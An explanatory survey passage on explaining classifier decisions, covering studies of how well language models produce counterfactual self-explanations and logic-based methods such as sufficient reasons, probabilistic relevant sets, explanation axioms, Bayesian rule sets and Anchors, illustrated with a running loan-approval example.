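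- Income: does a person of a given age and education earn more than $50,000? (1,920 combinations)
- House prices: does a house of a given area, with given numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, cost more than $1.5 million? (1,600 combinations)
- Heart disease: does a person of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have it? (1,936 combinations)

They asked each of seven models about every combination, which revealed each model's entire decision boundary. Whether the model was right about real incomes or houses didn't matter. They then asked each model to revise every combination so that the model's answer would change. To check a revision, they looked up the same model's answer for the revised combination in a separate conversation, where its earlier answer could not influence it.

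They use the same distance as MACE and report the excess distance, which is how much farther away a valid counterfactual is than the nearest one. For our loan applicant, the nearest approved application is 0.075 away. Advice to earn $100,000 and pay off all debt would be valid but 0.5 away, so its excess distance would be 0.425.

When the models were not told to keep the change small, their average validity was between 96% and 98% on the three tasks, but their counterfactuals were far from minimal. OpenAI's o3 achieved 100% validity on all three, with excess distances of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such a counterfactual shows the user that o3 classifies very large houses as expensive, but not where its decision boundary lies.

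Mayne and colleagues then asked for the smallest change that would alter the answer and explained in the prompt how to calculate the distance. Average validity fell from 97% to 36% on income, from 96% to 20% on house prices and from 98% to 27% on heart disease.

| Model | Excess distance with no limit on the change (income, houses, heart) | Validity when asked for the smallest change (income, houses, heart) |
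|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.15, 0.32, 0.19 | 50%, 15%, 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14, 0.41, 0.30 | 15%, 10%, 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.11, 0.35, 0.41 | 11%, 13%, 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.06, 0.30, 0.30 | 10%, 21%, 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.11, 0.37, 0.47 | 67%, 18%, 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15, 0.38, 0.34 | 52%, 19%, 19% |
| o3 | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 50%, 40%, 32% |

The valid answers to the second prompt were very close to minimal, with average excess distances of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. But these averages exclude invalid answers, and a tiny change works mainly when the original input is already near the boundary. The models found an exactly minimal counterfactual only 15% of the time on average, and 3% of the time with the first prompt.

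An applicant who follows excessive advice gets the loan but does far more than necessary. An applicant who earns $5,000 more because the advice said that would be enough, when the lender requires $15,000 more, will be refused again.

### Why the models miss their own boundaries

Mayne and colleagues tested three possible causes. The first was that a language model might have no stable boundary. They asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings, with some randomness in its answers. The answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91% of the failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 wordings.

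The second was poor arithmetic. Models without a reasoning stage correctly picked the closest of four houses to a given one 58% to 72% of the time, so poor arithmetic may be part of their problem. The reasoning models scored 98% or more, with o3 making no mistakes, but these models also missed their own boundaries.

The remaining possibility was that models struggle to predict their own answers. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Mayne and colleagues read 30 of these texts for the house-price task. None contained an explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer for the revised house. Instead, the model discussed what generally makes houses expensive, as if another classifier were making the decision. The researchers then prompted it to propose a revision, predict its own answer and adjust the revision, repeating this for at least five candidates. Validity rose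 only from 21% to 23%, and the predictions were often wrong. In one case, the model reasoned that taking 500 square feet off a 10,000-square-foot house would probably bring its price below $1.5 million because area is an important factor.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in another conversation. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from one model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reaches an answer. The trade-off itself is better established, because it persisted across 20 rewordings of each request, with more randomness in the answers, and under three other distance measures.

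A user who can query the model can search for counterfactuals directly instead of relying on the model to predict its own decisions. Mayne and colleagues found every minimal counterfactual by asking fewer than 2,000 short questions per task, and a method like Growing Spheres would need fewer for a single input. For longer inputs, the user can at least test the revised input in a new conversation before believing the model's explanation.

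### Do larger models do better?

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a strong relationship between performance and model size. They tested ten open models, from Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters to Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, on movie reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Each model classified a text, edited it minimally to change its own answer and then classified the edited text.

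Validity (called faithfulness in the paper) rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Averaged over three prompts, it rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest on reviews, and from 51% to 94% for Qwen on sentence pairs. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label.

The two studies conflict less than these summaries suggest. The smallest model in Mayne and colleagues' study has 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement in the newer study occurs below that size. Between 32 and 72 billion parameters, Qwen's validity went from 89% to 87% on reviews and stayed at 94% on sentence pairs. Llama's was already 90% on reviews at 8 billion. On sentence pairs it rose from 63% to 89% between 8 and 70 billion, but the study tested no Llama model between those sizes, so we can't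 tell where the rise occurred. The 12-point figure is an average over a steep rise followed by a plateau, so it is weak evidence about today's largest models.

The tasks also require different kinds of self-knowledge. A model that changes "dull" to "engaging" can predict with fair confidence that it will classify the result as positive, because almost any reader would. It has no similar consensus to rely on when predicting the square footage at which it will start to classify a house as expensive.

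Most importantly, only Mayne and colleagues compared the edits with a true minimum. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, and say that this doesn't show the edits to be minimal. With the plain prompt, the largest Qwen model's edits to reviews amounted to 22% of the text. In the example they give for their prompt, a movie that "was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. A single compliment might have been enough to change the classification. Their results show high validity but leave the amount of unnecessary change unknown, which is compatible with what Mayne and colleagues found when they set no limit on the change.

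Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a two-step prompt from *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), which has the model list the words behind its decision and then change as few of them as possible. Of the three prompts, it produced the edits closest to the original in 15 of 20 settings and the edits that best matched the human annotations, also in 15. Validity was higher than with the plain prompt in 11 settings and lower in 9, including all six with the three largest Qwen models. On reviews, the largest Qwen model's edits shrank from 22% to 11% of the text, while validity fell from 94% to 83%.

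Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that such explanations can look better without being more faithful. For the larger Qwen models, this might again reflect the trade-off between validity and minimality, since smaller edits are less likely to reach the boundary. The prompt that kept the original question and answer in the conversation while the model wrote its edit gave the highest validity in 12 of 20 settings, more often than any other prompt.

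### Training models to predict themselves

If models fail because their training doesn't reward self-prediction, rewarding it should help. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that collects examples suitable for this training. It samples a model's responses to real prompts, has a second model pick out odd behaviour, and tests possible causes by editing the prompt and sampling again. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

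Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether renaming the inputs would change the model's description. An edit counted as making a difference if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it changed it by at most 15. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on questions about their own behaviour. Both became much better at answering new questions, including ones about kinds of prompt that weren't in the training. This suggests that poor self-prediction isn't a fixed limit of language models.

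However, the training does not seem to have given the models special insight into themselves. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about each other, and each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. Tools that read a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve Opus's predictions.

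Recognising that a given edit would matter is also easier than coming up with one. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the explanations helped weak models predict that behaviour but misled strong ones with specific, confident counterfactuals that were often false. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that self-explanations help an observer predict a model's behaviour even without such training.

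A model may also fail to mention an influence that it can detect. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's original answer is that the motive is to be helpful. A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if inserting "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", and omit it if the answer stays the same.

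Ordinary fine-tuning taught Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to recognise which insertions had changed their answers. The correlation between their judgements and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66, but their explanations still mostly left those insertions out. Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models when an explanation mentioned an influential insertion or omitted one that had no influence. The correlation between influence and mention rose to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a set of questions not used in training. If half the insertions are influential and half are mentioned, a correlation of 0.66 means that the explanations correctly mention or omit about 83% of them.

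The skill carried over less well to other kinds of insertion. Training Llama on random words improved it somewhat on phrases that reveal the user's opinion, but training it on those phrases didn't help with random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues cannot yet explain the difference. Their method also starts from an edit that someone else has chosen, so it doesn't train a model to find the smallest edit that would change its answer, which the models in Mayne and colleagues' study could not do.

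## Sufficient reasons and rules that hold most of the time

A counterfactual shows how an input could have received a different decision. The opposite question is how much of the input could change without changing the decision. The lender refuses everyone with an income of $20,000, even people with no debt, so income alone explains the refusal of an applicant who earns that much. This explanation is also a rule, because it holds for every applicant with the same income.

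A program can prove such rules correct, but they often involve many features or apply to few other people. Boundary relaxation makes them more useful by replacing exact values with ranges or by tolerating some exceptions.

### What is enough to guarantee a decision

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. Researchers usually look for minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any one value is removed, and call them abductive explanations or prime implicants. A contrastive set is a minimal set of features for which the decision can change when they vary freely and the other features stay the same.

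Our refused applicant (income 4, debt 2) is 1.2 points short of approval. If income can vary, it can raise the score by at most 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points. If debt can vary, it can raise the score by at most 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 points. Either would be enough, so income by itself is a contrastive set, and so is debt. Neither value alone therefore guarantees the refusal, and the only sufficient reason is the two together.

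For the more cautious lender, which requires a score of at least 0.4, the pattern can be reversed. Take an applicant with an income of $20,000 and a debt of $48,000. The score can't exceed −0.4 with this income or 0.24 with this debt, so either value alone is sufficient for rejection. The decision can change only if both features are free to vary.

| Applicant | Minimal sufficient reasons | Contrastive sets |
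|---|---|---|
| Original lender, income 4, debt 2 | {income, debt} | {income} and {debt} |
| Cautious lender, income 2, debt 4.8 | {income} and {debt} | {income, debt} |

In both rows, every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with, or "hits", every contrastive set. This is always true, because fixing the features in a sufficient reason guarantees the decision. If a sufficient reason missed a contrastive set, all the features in that set would be free to vary, and the decision could change.

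Conversely, if a set of features hits every contrastive set, the features outside it don't include a complete contrastive set, so freeing them can't change the decision and the set is sufficient. The minimal sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the minimal sets that hit every contrastive set, and the same argument works with the roles exchanged. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, traces this duality to work by Raymond Reiter and adds that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves the duality for inputs with missing values too.

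The duality is useful when one kind of set is easier to find than the other. For a decision tree with yes-or-no features, a program can list all contrastive sets in polynomial time, but it cannot do the same for sufficient reasons, according to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021). For neural networks, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) recommends first computing the contrastive sets, then finding the smallest set that includes at least one feature from each. The second step is NP-hard, but modern solvers can handle it in practice, and this approach is often faster than searching for the smallest sufficient reason directly.

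A minimal sufficient reason is easier to find than the smallest one. The program starts with all the features fixed and frees them one at a time, fixing a feature again if freeing it would let the decision change. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2022) describes a shortcut for classifiers that add up one number per feature, such as the loan formula or a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. The program works out how far each feature could move the score towards the other decision, then fixes features, starting with the most influential, until the rest together can't move the score across the boundary. In the paper's example, the score clears the boundary by 9.25, and the five features could lower it by 6.43, 6.43, 5.90, 3.23 and 2.49. The last two together can lower it by only 5.72, so the first three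 form a sufficient reason.

### Widening values to ranges

"Income 4 and debt 2" guarantees refusal, but as a rule it applies only to people with exactly these figures. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) widen each value in a sufficient reason as far as possible without losing the guarantee. Their program takes the features one at a time. For a categorical feature, it tries adding each other value and keeps those that preserve the guarantee. For a numerical feature, it moves the upper and lower ends of the range outwards in small steps until the next step would break the guarantee.

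If the program widens income first, the refusal holds for any income below $55,000. Debt can then rise to its maximum but can't fall below $20,000, because someone with an income just under $55,000 and less debt than that would get the loan. The result is the rule "if income is below $55,000 and debt is at least $20,000, refuse". If the program widens debt first, it produces a different rule, "if income is at most $40,000 and debt is above $10,000, refuse".

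Both rules are always right. If applications are spread evenly over the possible range, the first covers 33% of them and the second 32%. The lender refuses 62.5% of applications, but no rule with one range per feature can cover more than a third without making mistakes, because such a rule covers a rectangle and the lender's boundary slopes.

The corners of the two rules touch the boundary at the applicant's two single-feature counterfactuals: an income of $55,000 with a debt of $20,000, and an income of $40,000 with a debt of $10,000. This match reflects a version of the duality that Izza and colleagues prove for ranges. To turn a complete collection of widened reasons into a contrastive explanation, one picks a feature from each reason and keeps only the values outside all of that feature's ranges. Picking debt every time leaves debts of at most $10,000, and picking income every time leaves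 incomes of at least $55,000. These limits also answer Amgoud and Cooper's objection that plain contrastive sets are useless to most people because "debt" alone doesn't specify how low the debt has to be.

Another example in *Delivering Inflated Explanations* shows that a sufficient reason can omit a feature that looks decisive. A student scores 5 in a quiz, 10 in an exam, 5 for homework and 8 for an optional project. The final score is the higher of the project mark and the weighted average of the other three marks (30% quiz, 60% exam, 10% homework), and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. The widened explanation for this student's B is a quiz mark of at most 6.6 and a project mark between 7 and 8.8. The perfect exam mark is missing because the project already secures a B, and with a quiz mark that low, no exam result can raise the grade to an A.

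Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests of 100 trees for 38 datasets. It could widen some values on all but three datasets, where the features appear to be yes-or-no, so widening a value would mean freeing the feature. An explanation took seven seconds on average, but 144 seconds on one breast cancer dataset. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) finds each end of a range directly by solving an optimisation problem, instead of widening the range in small steps. In the loan example, this could find the lowest income at which an applicant with a debt of $20,000 gets approval.

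These guarantees cover every combination of values, including impossible ones. If every applicant owes at least 30% of their income, someone earning $40,000 owes at least $12,000. That is too much for approval, so the income alone guarantees refusal. A method that ignores this constraint would still report income and debt together. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring constraints can greatly increase the number of redundant reasons. They remove redundant reasons by comparing which cases each one covers. "Income 4" explains every refusal that "income 4 and debt 2" explains and many others, so the longer reason is unnecessary.

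### Allowing exceptions

Widening makes a rule apply to more inputs but doesn't make it shorter. On the spam data in the random forest experiments, the average sufficient reason included 19 of the 57 features, which is too many for most readers to follow. Many of these features may be there only to exclude a few unusual cases.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, therefore require only that the decision stays the same with a probability of at least δ. They call a set S of features δ-relevant for an input x if

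P(f(y) = f(x) | y has the same values as x for the features in S) ≥ δ

where f is the classifier and y is a random input. In the language of rules, δ is a minimum precision, like the threshold in the rule-learning method Anchors. A sufficient reason is the special case δ = 1. For our applicant, with both features spread evenly over their ranges, the probabilities are:

| Fixed values | Probability of refusal |
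|---|---|
| None | 0.625 |
| Debt 2 | 0.55 |
| Income 4 | 0.80 |
| Income 4 and debt 2 | 1 |

"People with an income of $40,000 are refused" is therefore a valid explanation for δ = 0.8, and it uses half as many features as the sufficient reason. The table also shows that fixing an extra feature can lower the probability of refusal. A debt of $20,000 is below the average of $25,000, so fixing only the debt makes refusal less likely than fixing no features.

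This is a problem for the method of freeing one feature at a time. Take an applicant with an income of $60,000 and a debt of $24,000, who just misses approval, and let δ be 0.62. Freeing debt alone lowers the probability of refusal to 0.53, and freeing income alone lowers it to 0.61. Both values are below δ, so the program keeps both features, even though freeing them together would give 0.625, which is enough. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) introduces a variant of the definition without this defect and extends the duality to relevant sets. The counterpart of a relevant set is a set of features that, when free, changes the decision with more than a certain probability.

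### How hard it is to find short rules

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that for any δ from 0.5 up to but not including 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete. The NP part comes from searching through the possible sets, and the PP part comes from checking whether a large enough share of all the inputs matching a single set gets the same decision. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion sets, and checking one can involve up to a billion inputs. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) notes that experts assume NP^PP to be significantly harder than NP, the class used in the hardness results for nearest counterfactuals.

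Sampling makes checking a set much easier. By Wäldchen and colleagues' bound, 879 random inputs are enough to distinguish sets with a probability of at least δ from those below δ − 0.05 and be right at least two-thirds of the time. About 5,500 are enough to be right 99.9% of the time. Finding a small set remains hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set much closer to the smallest size than the trivial answer of including every feature.

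These results are about classifiers in general, but the problem is much easier for decision trees. Every input follows exactly one path through a tree, so a program can count the inputs on each path by multiplication and add up the counts, without sampling or listing any inputs. In the loan tree from earlier, which splits on whether debt is above $15,000, an income of $40,000 leaves two paths open. The path to refusal covers 3.5 of the 5 units of debt, so the probability of refusal is 0.70.

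Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) used this kind of counting in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* to find the smallest δ-relevant sets in trees up to 16 levels deep. The table shows the average number of features on an input's path and in its explanation.

| Dataset | Path | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 10.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
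| Chess endgames | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Letter recognition | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Spam | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Allowing up to 5% exceptions halved the length of explanations for spam but barely shortened those for letters. Finding the smallest sufficient set of features took between 0.4 and 18 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. Freeing one feature at a time took about a hundredth of a second and usually gave sets that were just as small. This method can get stuck, but on every dataset at least 96% of its sets contained no smaller sufficient set.

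*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends the fast method to decision diagrams and several kinds of logical formula. For naive Bayes classifiers, the running time also depends on the size of the numbers in the formula, so the method is fast only if these are small after rounding. These methods do not help with large neural networks, for which sampling and heuristics are still the realistic options.

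### Most of which inputs?

A sufficient reason depends only on which inputs are possible, but a δ-relevant set also depends on how common they are. With the same classifier throughout, "income 4" implies refusal with probability 0.80 when debts are spread evenly between nothing and $50,000. If people on this income owe at most $20,000, again spread evenly, the probability falls to 0.5. If they all owe $10,000 plus a quarter of their income, as most applicants did in the autoencoder example, the probability is 1.

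The hardness proof and the decision-tree experiments both assume uniform, independent features. This simplifies the counting, but a random combination of word frequencies rarely looks like an email. The spam result therefore shows that 3.7 features are enough for 95% of random combinations, but they may not be enough for 95% of real emails.

The choice of distribution also affects comparisons between methods, so "95% precise" means little unless the explanation also specifies the population. In the decision-tree study, Anchors had a target precision of 95% but achieved only 77% on the census data when the researchers measured it on uniform inputs. When Anchors also sampled uniformly, its precision rose to 94%, but its rules grew from 7 to 10 features. On the spam data, the same change raised precision only from 63% to 65%, so distribution doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

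### Requirements that no explainer can meet together

Allowing ranges or exceptions in an explanation improves one desirable quality but worsens another. Amgoud and Cooper study such conflicts for counterfactual explanations in general. They define an explainer as any function that takes a classifier and an input and returns a set of explanations, each made up of feature values. They list nine axioms that an explainer might satisfy.

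| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every input gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same decision get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation is part of the input. |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values that all inputs with this decision have. |
| Sceptical validity | Replacing exactly these values of the input, by any others, changes the decision. |
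| Novelty | An explanation shares no value with the input. |
| Strong validity | Every input with these values gets a different decision. |
| Weak validity | Putting these values into the original input changes its decision. |

Some axioms imply others; for example, strong validity implies weak validity. Amgoud and Cooper also prove that seven combinations of axioms are impossible to satisfy, and that each combination these results leave open has at least one explainer that satisfies it.

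One impossible combination is success, non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility, which means that no explainer can always give a non-empty explanation that is part of the input and shared by every input of the same class. For example, the lender also refuses an applicant with an income of $30,000 and a debt of $15,000. This applicant has no values in common with ours, so an explanation that is part of both applications must be empty.

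Giving up any one of the four requirements removes the conflict. The explainer could return no explanation, return an empty one, treat the two applicants differently, or mention values that one of them doesn't have. The conflict also disappears if all inputs of a class share a value. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, a classifier suggests an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It suggests the beach on all hot days and on no others, so "hot" can explain every beach suggestion.

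Success, feasibility and sceptical validity are also incompatible. Our applicant would get the loan with a debt of $5,000 but not with one of $30,000, so replacing the debt doesn't always change the decision. Replacing the income, or both values, doesn't always change it either. So no part of this application satisfies sceptical validity.

Looking for new values instead doesn't remove every conflict. Suppose a light is on when two switches are both up or both down. Each position of each switch occurs in one of these two inputs, so an explanation that applies to both inputs and shares no value with either would again have to be empty.

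The compatible axioms lead to five types of counterfactual explanation:

| What the explanation contains | For the refused applicant | Always exists |
|---|---|---|
| Values that every input with this decision has | None | No |
| Values of this input whose replacement, by any others, changes the decision | None | No |
| Values that no input with this decision has together | Income 4 and debt 1 | Yes |
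| The same, but with only values that are new to this input | Income 10 | No |
| New values that change the decision for this input | Debt 1 | Yes |

Amgoud and Cooper call the first two types necessary reasons and the other three sufficient reasons. "Sufficient reason" has a different meaning here, because the values in it lead to a different decision instead of guaranteeing the present one. Almost all existing counterfactual methods, including Wachter and colleagues' and DiCE, produce the fifth type and differ mainly in how they choose among the candidates. According to Amgoud and Cooper, the second, third and fourth types are new.

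They conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people best because they are short and cover many possible changes at once. "Because it's hot" is a better explanation for a trip to the beach than a list of colder days on which the friends would have gone elsewhere. But this advantage seems limited to features with few values. A numerical feature can nearly always change slightly, say by a dollar, without affecting the decision, so necessary reasons will seldom exist.

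Ranges can avoid this problem, because the theorems apply to exact values. The lender approves everyone who earns at least $100,000, so "income below $100,000" is a non-empty explanation that is part of every refused application, and replacing it always changes the decision. But no narrower range covers all the refusals, and this one is little help to an applicant who earns $40,000 and needs only $15,000 more to get the loan.

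## Learning if-then rules that describe a class

A single rule such as "income below $100,000" can cover every refusal, but several narrower rules can describe the class in more detail. Some methods learn such rules from past cases and use them in place of an opaque classifier, while others query an existing classifier and produce rules that describe its decisions. Either way, each condition usually limits a single feature, which restricts the shapes of the regions that the rules can describe.

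### Rules as boxes

The rule "if income is at least 5.5 and debt is at most 2, approve" covers a rectangle on a plot of income against debt. With more features, a rule covers a higher-dimensional box, and a set of rules for one class covers a union of boxes. The lender's boundary slopes, so these rules can only approximate it with a staircase-shaped edge.

Every application that meets this rule is approved, because the rule's worst corner lies exactly on the boundary. If applications are spread evenly, the rule covers 4.5 × 2 = 9 of the 50 units of area, or 18%. The best exact rule, with an income of at least 6.25 and a debt of at most 2.5, covers 18.75% of the area, which is half of all approvals. Two rules can cover two-thirds of the approvals and three can cover three-quarters, but it takes nine to reach 90% and nineteen to reach 95%.

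A single rule can cover more applications if it allows some exceptions. If we keep the debt limit at 2 and lower the income threshold to t, the box has an area of 2 × (10 − t), and the refused applications inside it form a triangle with an area of (5.5 − t)² / 3. For 95% precision, the triangle can take up 5% of the box, which gives t = 4.18 and raises coverage to 23.3%. The exceptions are all in one corner, so an applicant with an income of $42,000 and a debt of $20,000 satisfies the rule but is certain to be refused.

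Many rule learners also divide numerical features into fixed intervals before learning. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) notes that narrow intervals leave too few cases for a reliable rule, while wide ones make the rule imprecise. Wang's method can combine several intervals or categories in one condition, so one rule can describe married or divorced people in four states instead of eight rules. This shortens the rules, but they still describe boxes whose edges can't slope.

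### Bayesian rule sets

In *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (2017; shorter version 2016), Wang, Rudin and colleagues learn rules from past cases with known outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans. The rules form a new classifier that predicts the positive class when at least one rule applies and the negative class otherwise. They do not explain the lender's existing classifier, and the two classifiers may classify the same applicant differently.

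The method first collects candidate rules by finding combinations of conditions that are common among the positive cases. One advertising dataset produced a million candidates with up to three conditions each. When there are this many, the method keeps only the most informative ones, typically 5,000. It then looks for the most probable rule set A given the data S, which means maximising

log p(A) + log p(S | A)

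The first term, the prior, gives higher probability to sets of a few short rules. In one version, every candidate rule of a given length has the same small chance of being selected, and with the usual settings the expected number of rules of each length is about one. In another version, the number of rules and their lengths follow Poisson distributions.

The second term, the likelihood, rewards accuracy. It assumes that covered cases are positive with one unknown probability and uncovered cases are negative with another. Averaging over both probabilities gives

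p(S | A) ∝ B(TP + α₊, FP + β₊) × B(TN + α₋, FN + β₋)

where B is the beta function. TP and FP are the numbers of covered cases that are really positive and really negative, and TN and FN are the numbers of uncovered cases that are really negative and really positive. The α and β values express how accurate the user expects the rules to be.

The prior also makes the search faster, because it lets the program discard rules that cover too few cases. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates of some length and the best set contains at most three of them. With the usual settings, dropping one of three multiplies the prior by (1,000 − 3 + 1,000) / 3, or about 666, so a rule is worth keeping only if it raises the likelihood by at least that factor. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rule can raise the likelihood. With the settings from one of their demonstrations, the limit is roughly a doubling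 for each case covered. A rule that covers nine cases can then raise the likelihood by a factor of at most about 512, and one that covers ten by at most about 1,024, so the program can discard every candidate that covers fewer than ten cases.

As the search finds better sets, it lowers the limit on the number of rules and raises the minimum number of cases each rule must cover. In the demonstration on tic-tac-toe positions, this minimum rose from one to nine within ten steps, which eliminated 91% of the 84,429 candidates.

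The search itself is a form of simulated annealing:

1. Pick a case at random that the current rule set gets wrong.
2. If it is a positive case that no rule covers, add a rule that covers it or swap one in. If it is a negative case that some rule covers, remove or replace a rule.
3. Usually choose the rule that gives the set the highest precision, but sometimes choose at random.
4. Accept the new set if it is more probable. If it is less probable, accept it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
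5. Repeat, and return the best set found.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, with at most three conditions per rule. The table shows accuracy on five of them. C4.5 is a decision-tree method, and a support vector machine is a classifier that is usually hard to interpret.

| Dataset | Bayesian rule set | C4.5 | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 92% | 99% | 99% |
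| Heart disease | 85% | 76% | 81% | 86% |
| Census income | 83% | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| Chess | 89% | 97% | 91% | 99% |
| Connect-4 | 76% | 83% | 86% | 82% |

The rule sets' average rank across all ten datasets was 2.6, slightly better than random forests (2.7) and support vector machines (2.8). But ranks don't show the size of the losses, which reached ten percentage points on chess and Connect-4. Tic-tac-toe is an ideal case, because exactly eight short rules describe the positive class. In simulations, the search reliably recovered the true rules when they were among the candidates, but accuracy fell as the number of features grew. Wang and colleagues conclude that limiting the model to short rules lowers accuracy, and that the search lowers it very little.

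### Rule sets that cover nearly every case

A rule set needs a default decision for cases that no rule covers, and sometimes the default decides most cases. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) found that rules from IDS, an established method, covered only 6% of people in the census income data. The classifier was still right 81% of the time, but for most people the only explanation for its decision was that no rule applied to them.

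Their own method, GRA, maximises coverage directly. It takes candidates from a boosted tree ensemble, in which every path from root to leaf is a rule, and keeps the rules that are accurate and short enough. It then selects the rule with the highest coverage, discards any others that overlap too much with it, and repeats this until it has a set number of rules or no candidates remain. A faster variant, GDY, penalises the average overlap instead of limiting the overlap between each pair of rules.

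The table shows averages over twelve datasets, two of them on diagnosing dementia.

| Method | Coverage | Accuracy | Conditions in the longest rule | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRA | 97% | 85% | 4 | 7 |
| GDY | 91% | 84% | 4 | 7 |
| DefragTrees | 90% | 76% | 10 | 6 |
| IDS | 35% | 82% | 4 | 8 |
| RIPPER | 31% | 80% | 5 | 7 |

Antony and colleagues report that GRA has more than 2.5 times the average coverage of "the next best algorithm", by which they mean IDS, the next best in accuracy. DefragTrees already covered 90% of cases, but with longer rules and lower accuracy. GRA's improvement is to combine high coverage with short, accurate rules. Its accuracy was within three percentage points of a random forest's on every dataset.

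They also give a proof that GRA's coverage is at least a certain fraction of the best possible, but the proof seems to have a gap. The algorithm limits a new rule's overlap with each earlier rule separately, whereas the proof assumes the same limit on the new rule's overlap with all earlier rules combined.

Low coverage isn't always a fault, either. A perfect set of approval rules for the loan classifier would cover only 37.5% of applications, and the default would correctly refuse the rest. But refused applicants, who are the most likely to want an explanation, would not get one.

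### Anchors: one reliable rule for one decision

To understand the lender's existing classifier, an applicant needs a rule that describes it. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a rule that applies to the input and has a precision of at least τ, usually 95%. An anchor is similar to a δ-relevant set from the previous section, except that it can contain ranges and the method prefers the anchor with the highest coverage.

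The search builds the rule one condition at a time. Suppose we cut the range of each loan feature into quarters, so that the conditions true of our refused applicant (income 4, debt 2) include "income at most $50,000" and "debt above $12,500". With applications spread evenly, the search goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to everyone. Its precision for refusal is 62.5%.
2. Try each condition on its own. "Income at most $50,000" has a precision of 91.7%, the highest of any, while "debt above $12,500" has 71.9%.
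3. Since 91.7% is below 95%, try adding a second condition. With "debt above $12,500", precision rises to 99.3%.
4. Return the rule "if income is at most $50,000 and debt is above $12,500, refuse".

This rule covers 37.5% of applications, while a rule without exceptions can cover at most a third.

For an opaque classifier, the program has to estimate each rule's precision by running the classifier on random inputs that satisfy the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine and each query is a pull. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision and samples from two rules at a time, the one with the highest estimate and whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops comparing them when the second can't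 be better than the first by more than a small tolerance, then samples from the first until it is clear whether its precision exceeds τ. Telling 91.7% from 95% takes several hundred queries. The full method also keeps the ten best partial rules at each stage instead of one, so an early mistake is less likely to spoil the result.

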